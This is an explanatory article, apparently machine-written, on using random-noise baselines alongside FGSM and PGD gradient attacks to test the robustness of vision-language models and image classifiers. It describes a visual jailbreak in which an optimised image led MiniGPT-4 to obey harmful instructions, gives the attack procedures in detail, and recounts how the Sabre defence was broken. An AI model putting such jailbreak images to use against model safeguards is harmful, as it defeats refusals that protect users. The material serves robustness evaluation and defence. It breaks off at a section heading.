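# Random-noise baselines and gradient attacks as controls in robustness tests of multimodal models

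## What is compared: clean inputs, random noise, one gradient step and many

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Changes to an image that a person would barely notice can alter the answer, so evaluators change images on purpose and count how often the model fails. A noise baseline uses random changes, drawn without reference to the model, while a gradient attack uses changes computed from the model's own parameters to push the answer in a chosen direction. Evaluators who run both on the same items can use each result to interpret the other. The method also applies to models that take audio input.

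Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, gave MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, a photograph of a panda together with harmful instructions, and the model mostly refused. When they replaced the photograph with an optimised version in which no colour value had moved by more than 16 steps on the 0–255 scale, the model mostly obeyed. They drew 100 answers for each instruction and sorted them by hand. The optimised pattern is the obvious explanation for the change, but perhaps any noise of that size would have had the same effect. Comparing only the clean and attacked images cannot separate these explanations. It helps to also test the same panda with random noise of the same size and the panda after a single gradient step.

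### How pixels reach the language model

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. The first component of a VLM, the vision encoder, cuts the grid into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A second component, the projection, converts these vectors to the width that the language model uses for words. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, write the resulting input as

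H₀ = [P(φ(x)) ; Hᵗ]

where x is the image, φ the encoder, P the projection and Hᵗ the vectors of the text prompt. The semicolon places one sequence after the other.

The sizes differ from model to model. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and averages the patch vectors down to 256. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network to merge each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also adds features from intermediate levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so a disturbance in the image reaches the language model at several layers. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that the language model in the older Qwen2.5-VL receives the patch vectors "like the embedding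 of any other token".

An evaluator can differentiate through this whole chain. Let the loss L be a number that is low when the model gives a specified text high probability and high when it does not. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the model, computes the derivative of L with respect to each colour value in the image, which is how fast L would rise if that value increased slightly. The list of these derivatives is the gradient, ∇ₓL. The evaluator can use it to decide whether to raise or lower each value by a small amount, and expect the loss to change in the intended direction.

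Text cannot be changed gradually. No word lies a tenth of the way from "panda" to "table", so a search over text has to swap whole tokens and test the result. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) gives this difference between continuous pixels and discrete tokens as a reason why images are far easier to manipulate. Qi and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on MiniGPT-4, where their image filled 32 positions in the model's input. Optimising 32 text tokens towards the same goal took about 12 times as much computation. There are also far more possible images than texts of this length. By their count, a 224 × 224 colour picture has about 10^362,507 possible settings, while 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 have 10^128.

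### Size, access and goal

The perturbation δ is the altered image minus the original, value by value. Two norms measure its size. L∞ is the largest single change, and L2 is the square root of the summed squares. If three values change by +16, −16 and +4, the L∞ norm is 16 and the L2 norm is √528, or about 23. The budget ε is the largest change the test allows to any value, so it limits L∞. Papers usually write it as a fraction, such as 16/255.

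The L∞ and L2 norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Changing one value by 200 gives a norm of 200 on both. Changing all 2.4 million values of a Gemma-sized image by 16 gives an L∞ norm of 16 but an L2 norm of about 24,800. "Noise of the same size" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator names the norm. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that limits on these norms match real threats poorly. They defend such limits because they make a test exact, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser conditions too.

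Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they need. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model and its parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box test, the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs, and often has to rely on transfer, which means optimising the image on one model and giving it to another. Transferred attacks can be much weaker. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) reports that images produced by iterative attacks on TCL, a model that matches pictures to captions, succeeded in 59.58% and 69.53% of cases on TCL itself, for the two directions of matching, and in 10.83% to 23.12% of cases on three other models. Generating random noise requires no access to the model, so an evaluator can apply it unchanged to a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

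An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct text to produce any wrong or degraded answer. A targeted attack lowers the loss on a particular output to produce that output. A jailbreak image, optimised so that a model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse, is targeted in this technical sense, although the text used for optimisation need not resemble the later request. Qi and colleagues optimised theirs on 66 derogatory sentences, and the model then followed instructions on other subjects. A noise baseline is less informative for a targeted attack, because noise may well spoil an answer but will almost never produce one chosen sentence. A noise result of zero is therefore almost certain in a strictly targeted test.

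### Random noise

Gaussian noise adds to each colour value an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) uses this form, and a larger σ makes the grain more visible. The draws can be arbitrarily large. About a third exceed σ in size, and in an image with 2.4 million values one or two will exceed 5σ. Gaussian noise with σ = ε therefore exceeds an L∞ budget of ε throughout the image, even though its L2 norm is about the same as that of a perturbation that changes every value by exactly ε.

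Uniform noise changes each input value by an amount drawn uniformly from between −ε and +ε. This stays within the budget, but most changes are well below the limit, so the L2 norm of the noise is about 58% of the maximum allowed. A variant changes each value by either +ε or −ε, with equal probability. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used both forms as controls in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

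Salt-and-pepper noise sets a randomly chosen fraction p of the pixels to black or white and leaves the rest unchanged. A dark pixel that turns white changes by almost the full range, so the L∞ norm of the noise is close to its maximum even when p is very small. This noise therefore imitates a faulty sensor reasonably well but is a bad match for an attack with an L∞ budget of 16/255.

For both Gaussian and uniform noise, the last step is clipping, which sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and those above 255 to 255. Clipping removes much of the noise in very dark or very bright images.

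### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, +1 or −1, and discards its magnitude. A targeted attack subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the result is also clipped to the valid range.

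Three pixels are enough to work through it. Suppose a grey image has the values x = (120, 130, 60), and a toy model computes the score

s = 0.02·x₁ − 0.03·x₂ + 0.01·x₃

and refuses when s is negative. Here s = 2.4 − 3.9 + 0.6 = −0.9, so the model refuses. Take s itself as the quantity to raise. Its gradient is the list of weights, (0.02, −0.03, 0.01), with signs (+1, −1, +1). With ε = 16 the step is (+16, −16, +16) and the new image is (136, 114, 76). The score becomes 2.72 − 3.42 + 0.76 = 0.06, and the model complies. No other change within the budget would have raised s further, because for a linear score like this one FGSM is exact.

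Coin-toss noise of ±16 has eight equally likely patterns, whose effects on s range from −0.96 to +0.96 and average zero. Only one of them, the FGSM pattern, lifts the score above zero, so this noise succeeds in 12.5% of draws. Uniform noise with the same budget has to land very near the FGSM pattern to succeed, which happens about once in 5,500 draws. Both are "random noise at ε = 16", but they give very different baselines. Real images have millions of values instead of three, which makes noise far less likely to succeed, and the next section derives why.

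### Many gradient steps

A neural network is not linear, and the gradient at the clean image may point the wrong way a few grey levels further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard iterative attack. It runs as follows:

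1. Start from the original image plus a uniform random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a step α, usually smaller than ε, in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid range to the edge of that range.
4. Repeat the second and third operations for a fixed number of iterations.

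In symbols, with Π for the projection,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ)) )

On the toy model, PGD does no better than FGSM. The gradient is the same everywhere, so every step moves the image toward the same corner, and the projection stops it exactly where FGSM put it. Any advantage PGD shows on a real model comes from the loss curving within the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to end up close to PGD.

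Attack settings vary widely. *HQA-VLAttack* used ten steps of 0.5/255 within a budget of 2/255, while Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 iterations. Rounding might also remove part of a perturbation, because the attack works with fractions and an image file stores whole numbers. A change of less than one grey level might be lost when the file is saved. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which applies PGD to four VLMs including Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5, stores the finished images with 8 bits per value.

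Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. Their evidence came from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so it does not settle how close PGD comes to the worst case for a VLM with billions of parameters and free-form answers.

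### Counting failures

The attack success rate is the share of test items on which the model's output counts as a failure. Rates are hard to compare, even for the same attack on different models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded in more than 45% of cases on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but in around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget.

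Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how two rates with the same name can measure different things. The most common problem is a difference in the number of tries. If one answer fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in K independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, a figure from a published comparison of text jailbreaks, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unmodified prompts, without any attack, from Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study that took one answer to each of the same prompts had reported 31%. A noise baseline with one draw is therefore a poor control for an attack that gets 50 attempts. A matched control gives both the same number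 of tries, perturbation size and preprocessing.

The judge, the person or program that decides what counts as a failure, distorts the rate too. If it recognises true failures at a rate TPR and wrongly flags harmless answers at a rate FPR, then a true failure rate α appears on average as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

When the judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on noisy and attacked images, the difference between the two measured rates is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true gap of 30 points is measured as 24, which is tolerable. When the judge's TPR or FPR differs between the two sets of images, the measured rates can differ even if the true rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected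 measured rates are 46% and 60%. The same can happen in image tests if one kind of perturbation produces garbled answers that the judge mistakes for compliance.

### Subtracting one result from another

C, N, F and P are the failure rates on clean, noisy, FGSM and PGD inputs. The controls use three subtractions between these rates, each of which should isolate the effect of a single change.

| Subtraction | What it estimates | What else may have changed |
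|---|---|---|
| N − C | the effect of disturbing the image | the result holds for one type of noise only |
| F − N | the effect of knowing the gradient | the L2 norm, if the noise is uniform; the number of tries |
| P − F | the effect of repeated steps | the random start; the number of restarts |

The right-hand column suggests some fixes. Coin-toss noise has the same L∞ and L2 norms as an FGSM perturbation before clipping, so it gives the cleanest value for F − N. The basic iterative method, which Carlini and colleagues describe as PGD without the random start, can be added between FGSM and PGD to show what the random start contributes.

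Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs to resist attacks. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and, at a budget of 8/255, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. PGD therefore lowered accuracy by 10.3 points more than FGSM's single step did. Because the table has no row for random noise, a reader cannot tell how much of FGSM's 31.2-point drop noise alone would have caused.

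The three differences sum to P − C whatever the four numbers are, so the sum doesn't show that each difference is the share of a separate cause. One problem is that the effect of noise can be negative. *SmoothGuard* (2025) reports a defence that adds Gaussian noise to a multimodal model's inputs and aggregates the answers. On a set of unsafe requests, it lowered the attack success rate from 0.588 to 0.309 at σ = 0.10. The aggregation may explain some of that drop, but if noise alone can lower the failure rate, F − N will exceed F − C, and "the share due to the gradient" will be above 100%. The gradient's effect can also be understated, because if noise already breaks 80% of items, the gradient can add at most 20 percentage points, however powerful it is.

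The effects of adding steps and adding starts also overlap. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' trained network scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start. Increasing the steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and increasing the starts to 20 lowered it by 2.8. Doing both lowered it by 3.9, slightly less than the sum, presumably because the longer run and the extra starts fooled the network on some of the same images.

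### Attribution and checking

Evaluators run these controls for two purposes that call for different designs. One is to attribute an effect to its cause, as with the panda. In an early example, Goodfellow and colleagues applied such a control to training. A network trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9% of FGSM test images, against 89.4% for the same kind of network without such training. To check whether training on any noisy images would have been enough, they trained further networks on coin-toss noise and on uniform noise, and these misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM test images. Training on noise had barely helped, so the improvement could be attributed to the gradient. More recently, *VLMInferSlow* (2025), a black-box study of images that make VLMs slow to answer, compared its attacks with Gaussian noise and JPEG compression for a similar reason.

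The other purpose of the noise baseline is to check that the attack was run correctly. A gradient attack could have found any noisy image within the budget, so if noise breaks the model on items where PGD failed, PGD missed images that break the model. The cause may be a programming error, too few steps, or gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are a poor guide for the attack and the model looks robust when it is not. The same reasoning applies when FGSM beats PGD. Carlini and colleagues include both comparisons in a checklist, which is discussed again with the Sabre defence below.

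For attribution, the noise should get exactly as many tries as the attack, and the average result is what matters. For checking, more draws are always better. A single success on an item that PGD could not break is informative, but finding no successes is much less so. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, while an attacker who follows the gradient may find one in a few hundred steps.

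## Image classifiers: why random noise is so much weaker than a gradient step

In the three-pixel example above, one coin-toss pattern in eight did as well as FGSM, but in a photograph almost none do. A linear classifier is enough to show why.

### The linear case

Let a model multiply each of its d input values by a weight and add up the results, giving the score w·x, and let its answer change when the score crosses a threshold. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. FGSM gives every δᵢ the same sign as its weight wᵢ, so no term cancels another, and the score rises by

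ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. With coin-toss noise, each term is +ε|wᵢ| or −ε|wᵢ| with equal probability, so the average change is zero. The variances of independent terms add up, which gives a standard deviation of

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂

The FGSM shift is therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the standard deviation of the shift caused by random noise, whatever the budget. This ratio is only 1.6 in the three-pixel model. It ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all d weights have the same magnitude.

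A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. If the weights resemble independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, their average absolute value is τ√(2/π), or about 0.80τ. That makes ‖w‖₁ close to 0.80τd and ‖w‖₂ close to τ√d, so the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is close to √(2d/π), or about 310.

With τ = 0.001 per grey level and a budget of one grey level, FGSM raises the score by 120, while the score change from coin-toss noise has a standard deviation of 0.39. About one noise draw in 1,000 achieves 1% of the FGSM shift, and fewer than one in 10^208 achieves 10%. If the score has to rise by 10 to change the answer, FGSM needs a budget of 0.083 grey levels. Coin-toss noise needs about 11 grey levels, 133 times as much, to succeed in 1% of draws.

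Goodfellow and colleagues used this growth with dimension to explain adversarial examples. Adding pixels increases a perturbation's total effect on the score without increasing its L∞ norm. They tested the linear case on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a 0–1 scale. They also pointed out that zero-mean noise often makes an input easier to classify, which in the linear case happens in half of all draws.

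Trying more noise patterns on each image helps little. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 per image as a check on an attack, but the best of 10,000 would typically shift a linear score by only 3.9 standard deviations, or 1.2% of the FGSM shift in the example.

### What a gap between FGSM and PGD indicates

In the three-pixel example, as with any linear score, PGD can at best match FGSM. Each term wᵢδᵢ is at most ε|wᵢ|, so no perturbation within the budget can raise the score by more than ε‖w‖₁. PGD still can't beat FGSM with clipping, because FGSM already moves each value as far as allowed in its best direction. To be sure of matching FGSM from a random start, PGD needs the step size times the number of steps to be at least 2ε, because a value may have to cross the whole interval from −ε to +ε.

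If PGD finds a higher loss than FGSM on a real model, the gradient must have changed sign for some input values within the budget. A classifier with a linear score for each of several classes also has a curved loss, because the best direction depends on which wrong class is closest, so the curvature need not come from the network's layers. Equal failure rates under the two attacks don't prove that the loss is linear, because both attacks may already break every item, or the loss may curve without changing the signs that FGSM uses.

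Evaluators can also measure the curvature directly. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) studied networks trained on FGSM images. They measured local linearity as the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at the same image plus uniform noise, a definition that *SORA* (2026) restates. The cosine equals 1 when the two gradients point the same way and falls towards 0 as they become unrelated. The noise probes the loss around the image, so it doesn't have to cause a failure.

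Results from FGSM training show how badly the linear approximation can break down. Without early stopping, the training ended in "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network learns to resist the single step but not stronger attacks. The network's accuracy under such attacks was 0%, compared with about 50% for a network trained with ten-step PGD.

Ordinary networks are not exactly linear within the perturbation budget. Many are piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into regions and the network is linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its FGSM version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them is significantly less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation of Goodfellow's explanation. The finding does refute exact linearity, but FGSM needs much less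 than that. If each boundary changes the gradient only slightly, most of the gradient's signs can stay the same across many boundaries.

### How far the √d gap extends to deep networks

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared how far, in L2 norm, an input must move in a random direction and in the worst direction to reach the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. For a linear classifier, the worst direction is along the weight vector. In d dimensions, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/√d of its length along that vector, so it must be about √d times as long as a worst-case perturbation to reach the boundary.

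For linear classifiers, they proved that the ratio is on the order of √d with high probability, although the constants for a single random direction are loose. At the setting they plot, their formulas place the ratio between 0.31√d and 33√d, or between 120 and 12,800 for the 224 × 224 image. For a two-class problem, this guarantee holds with a probability of only 70%.

The theorem is much tighter for semi-random noise, which is the worst combination of m randomly drawn directions. The required length is close to √(d/m) times the adversarial length, so if m is 1% of d, it is only about ten times as long. Combining random patterns is far more effective than choosing among them. For the 224 × 224 image, the best single pattern out of 10,000 has about 1% of the effect of the worst perturbation of the same length, while the best combination of 10,000 patterns has about 26%. Gradients make it possible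 to find such combinations, but a noise baseline does not include this search.

For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem requires a nearly flat decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues define the boundary's curvature using the largest ball that fits against it on either side. When m is 1% of d, the ball's radius must be roughly 500 times the distance to the nearest adversarial image. For a single random direction in the 224 × 224 case, it must be about 800 million times that distance. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the √d gap may well hold without it, although the theorem does not guarantee the gap for a real network.

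The experiments are more reassuring. Fawzi and colleagues measured the ratio on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset, using networks from 2014 or earlier. For every m they list, down to 1% of d, the average was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted √(d/m). These measurements confirm a tenfold gap directly, but the gap of several hundred for one random direction is extrapolated from them.

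Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, studied uniform noise under an L∞ limit, the case evaluators usually face. They scaled the noise up until a chosen share of draws changed the label, then divided its size by that of the smallest adversarial perturbation. For a linear classifier, this ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times a factor that depends on the chosen share but is bounded regardless of the image. If the weights point in a random direction, the norm ratio is again about 310 for the 224 × 224 image. If all the weight is on one input value, the norm ratio is 1, so the noise needs to be only as large as the adversarial perturbation, up to that factor.

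Their condition for nonlinear networks is that, around the point of the decision boundary closest to the image, the boundary stays between two parallel planes, at least as far out as the noise reaches. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and reused it for VGG-19, a 2014 network for photographs. On 200 photographs, their estimate was close to the measured robustness for every norm they tried.

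Franceschi and colleagues also tested the rounding error from storing an image with fewer colour levels, which they treated as uniform noise. Most of their 8,000 photographs kept their label when stored with only 3 bits. If the eight levels are evenly spaced, the rounding error is up to about 16 grey levels. With changes limited to the same size, Qi and colleagues got MiniGPT-4 to comply with requests it had refused. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison only illustrates scale.

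The prediction was less accurate when the noise affected only nearly white pixels, so the effect of noise can depend on where it falls as well as on its size. Across 30,000 photographs, the measured ratio mostly stayed between half and twice √d, but it exceeded twice √d for images with a lot of white. Franceschi and colleagues suspect that white pixels often belong to the background, so the network's weights on them are not typical.

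For the 896 × 896 images that Gemma 3 takes, √(2d/π) is about 1,240. This is only an order-of-magnitude guide for a VLM, because the theorems concern classifiers with fixed labels, and a VLM answers in text, which can fail in many ways.

### What errors in noise reveal about nearby attacks

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that random noise and adversarial attacks find points in the same set of errors, and that a classifier's failure rate in noise predicts how close the nearest adversarial image is.

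The argument again starts from a flat boundary, at L2 distance D from the clean image. Gaussian noise crosses the boundary when its component in that one direction exceeds D. This component has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has, so the error rate μ fixes the distance:

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 on a 0–1 pixel scale, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, which is 5.5 for the 32 × 32 colour images in Ford and colleagues' example and 39 for a 224 × 224 image. An evaluator who sees one failure in a hundred draws of length 39 should expect an adversarial image about 167 times closer to the original than the noisy images are. Its colour values change by only about 0.15 grey levels on average, so rounding to whole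 grey levels would erase almost all of the changes.

The √d gap and this link between noise and attacks come from the same geometry. Random noise is weak in a high-dimensional image because almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary. For the same reason, if even a small share of noise samples cross the boundary, it must be very close to the image.

To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of an image, and compared it with the distance to the closest error PGD could find. Most images, among both small and large photographs, lay near the predicted line. For one panda photograph, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only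 0.024, so an estimate based on the rate of one kind of error in noise can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

They also use a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary. For any model with error rate μ below one half in Gaussian noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. But the theorem measures distance from the noisy images, while an attack usually starts from the clean one. Networks trained to resist attacks also deviate from the flat-boundary model. One photograph classifier trained this way had its nearest errors further away than the formula predicts, and a handwritten-digit classifier gained resistance to small attacks without getting better in noise.

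Testing a defence with Gaussian noise is an easy way to spot signs that it may not improve adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to hide gradients without improving robustness. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise either, so a noise test would have raised suspicion earlier.

The formula also shows that a noise test without failures rules out little. If an evaluator sees no failures in 300 draws at σ = 0.1, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, and a flat boundary would be at least 0.23 from the input. With a thousand times as many draws (300,000) and still no failures, that minimum distance rises to 0.43, which is less than double.

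### Matching noise to an attack by size

When the noise and the attack differ in size as well as direction, comparing them mixes the two effects. The root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is the L2 norm divided by √d, shows differences in size in the same units as the budget. For an FGSM perturbation it is exactly ε, as *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) notes. The sizes below are for a 224 × 224 colour image before clipping.

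| Perturbation | Largest change | RMS size | Effect on a linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | ε | rises by ε‖w‖₁ |
| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | ε | 0.89ε | rises by about 0.86ε‖w‖₁ |
| Coin-toss noise, ±ε | ε | ε | standard deviation ε‖w‖₂ |
| Uniform noise from −ε to ε | ε | 0.58ε | standard deviation 0.58ε‖w‖₂ |
| Gaussian noise, σ = ε | about 4.5ε | ε | standard deviation ε‖w‖₂ |

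Uniform noise has an RMS size of ε/√3, so the ratio between FGSM and noise rises from 310 for coin-toss noise to 536 for uniform noise, even though both kinds of noise obey the same L∞ limit. Widening the uniform noise to ±1.73ε restores the RMS size to ε but breaks the L∞ limit.

The random start also changes the size of an attack. *SORA* describes a common version of FGSM that starts at a uniformly random point, takes a step of 10/255 and then clips the perturbation to a budget of 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the random start reduces the expected size of the perturbation. A PGD perturbation can also be smaller than its budget allows, because some values may end up inside the limit. Evaluators should therefore measure the finished perturbation and match the noise to its size. Randomly rearranging the perturbation's values produces noise with the same L∞ and L2 norms.

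Clipping to the valid pixel range can undo the match in size between the noise and the attack. Suppose noise adds 16 to two pixels with values 250 and 100. The first can rise by only 5, so the L2 norm of the change falls from 22.6 to 16.8. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) gives an exact way to scale up the noise so that it has the intended norm after clipping. Each pixel value changes by the scaled amount or by its distance to the limit of the range, whichever is smaller. Sorting the values by the scale at which they reach the limit makes it possible to solve for the right scale directly. In the example, a scale of 1.38 restores the L2 norm, but the second pixel now changes by 22, which exceeds an L∞ budget of 16. With an L∞ attack, it is better to clip both perturbations in the same way and report their final sizes.

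Many models also standardise their input by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. A budget of ε in the image then becomes ε divided by that standard deviation, and the clipping limits change too, as *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) describes for classifiers of financial charts. If a channel's standard deviation is 0.25 and an evaluator adds noise of 16/255 after standardising, the image changes by only 4 grey levels, a quarter of the change from an attack that used the budget correctly.

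Rounding matters mainly at small budgets. Uniform noise between −1 and +1 grey levels has an RMS size of 0.58. Rounding turns half the values into 0 and the rest into ±1, which raises the RMS size to 0.71. It doesn't change an FGSM perturbation with a budget of one grey level. Resizing has a larger effect. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the RMS size of independent noise, while a pattern that is constant across each block keeps its full size. Noise added before the image is shrunk is therefore a weak control for a smooth attack pattern, even if the two were the same size in the original file.

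File compression can matter more than the noise. Ford and colleagues tested a network they had trained on Gaussian noise, using photographs with the most severe noise in a standard test set. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published copies, which were stored as JPEG files. People could hardly see the difference between the two versions. If only the noisy images pass through JPEG compression, the noise baseline may largely measure the effect of compression.

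The right match depends on the question:

- **Does the gradient's direction matter?** Coin-toss noise is the match for FGSM, and the shuffled perturbation is the match for PGD.
- **Would a typical image within the attacker's budget fail?** Uniform noise with the same L∞ limit answers this, because it samples evenly from everything the attack is allowed to do. Its smaller L2 norm is then part of the answer and needs no correction.
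- **Would ordinary disturbance of similar strength cause the failure?** Gaussian noise with the same RMS size is a reasonable stand-in for sensor noise, and its failure rate can go into Ford and colleagues' formula. Its larger individual changes make it unsuitable for checking an L∞ attack.
- **How much weaker is noise than the attack?** A single noise level often gives a failure rate of zero, which leaves the ratio unknown. Evaluators can instead increase the noise until it reaches a chosen failure rate and compare the sizes, as Franceschi and colleagues did.

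If the noise is smaller than the attack, as in a VLM toxicity test discussed below, a higher failure rate under attack may partly reflect the difference in size. If the noise is larger and still causes fewer failures, the mismatch strengthens the evidence that the attack's optimised pattern causes the extra failures, provided that increasing the noise does not lower the failure rate.

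## The Sabre defence: an iterative attack that did worse than a single step

A gradient attack may rarely succeed because the model is robust or because the evaluator ran the attack incorrectly. Sabre, a classifier defence that Diallo and Patras presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, looked robust because of a mistake in the attack. Sabre filters noise from each input before classifying it. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, succeeded in 11% of cases at a budget of 8/255, compared with 29% against the strongest earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line of the evaluation code, and the attack then succeeded every time.

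### Warning signs in the published results

Sabre's published accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. With the same budget and enough steps, PGD should cause at least as many errors as FGSM. On Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of single words, the reported accuracy even rose under attack, from 83.57% on clean recordings to 91.21% under FGSM, 95.40% under 7 steps of PGD and 95.68% under 20.

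Sabre also appeared to keep an accuracy of roughly 93% at a budget of 0.5 on a 0–1 scale. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier can only guess. Carlini found both problems by giving GPT-4 a screenshot of the paper and the 2019 checklist from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and verified them himself.

Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters more strongly when an input contains more noise, so an attacked recording can come out cleaner than an untouched one. If this is right, random noise of the same size should raise accuracy about as much as PGD did. They had not run that control because, they said, their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them and look only at the loss.

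They also argued that iterative attacks beat single-step ones only if they leave already misclassified inputs alone. This is a fair point about the usual form of PGD, which keeps changing an image after the model misclassifies it and may make the classification correct again. Saving the best image from all the steps solves this problem. But the problem can't explain Sabre's results, because accuracy fell close to zero with the same evaluation code once Carlini had corrected the gradient.

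### What the code did

Some defences contain an operation, such as rounding, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Evaluators can still attack them with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real operation when computing the model's output, but uses the gradient of a simpler function when working backwards. For a filter that changes its input only slightly, evaluators usually choose a function that returns its input unchanged.

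Sabre's filter was differentiable, but the evaluation code applied BPDA to it anyway, replacing a correct gradient with a much less useful one. Carlini removed the approximation and reran the original evaluation. On the MNIST handwritten digits, accuracy at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5% with 7 PGD steps and to 0% with 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras then released three revised versions of the code, and Carlini broke each of them with another small change.

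| Release | Problem with the gradient | Result after Carlini's change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced the filter's correct gradient | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | a new rounding step had a gradient pointing away from errors | 79% accuracy on MNIST, 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third | rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, down from an apparent 90% |
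| Fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100%, for unknown reasons | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

The 79% on MNIST comes from the rounding, which turned every pixel black or white. A 2017 study had already reported 87% accuracy for rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seems to have made the classifier less robust. Carlini trained the model behind the second release's CIFAR-10 result himself, using the published code, because Diallo and Patras had not yet provided theirs. For the fourth release, he reversed the direction of every PGD step. This reduced accuracy to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. He sent the successful images to Diallo and Patras, who did not check them.

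### Gradient masking

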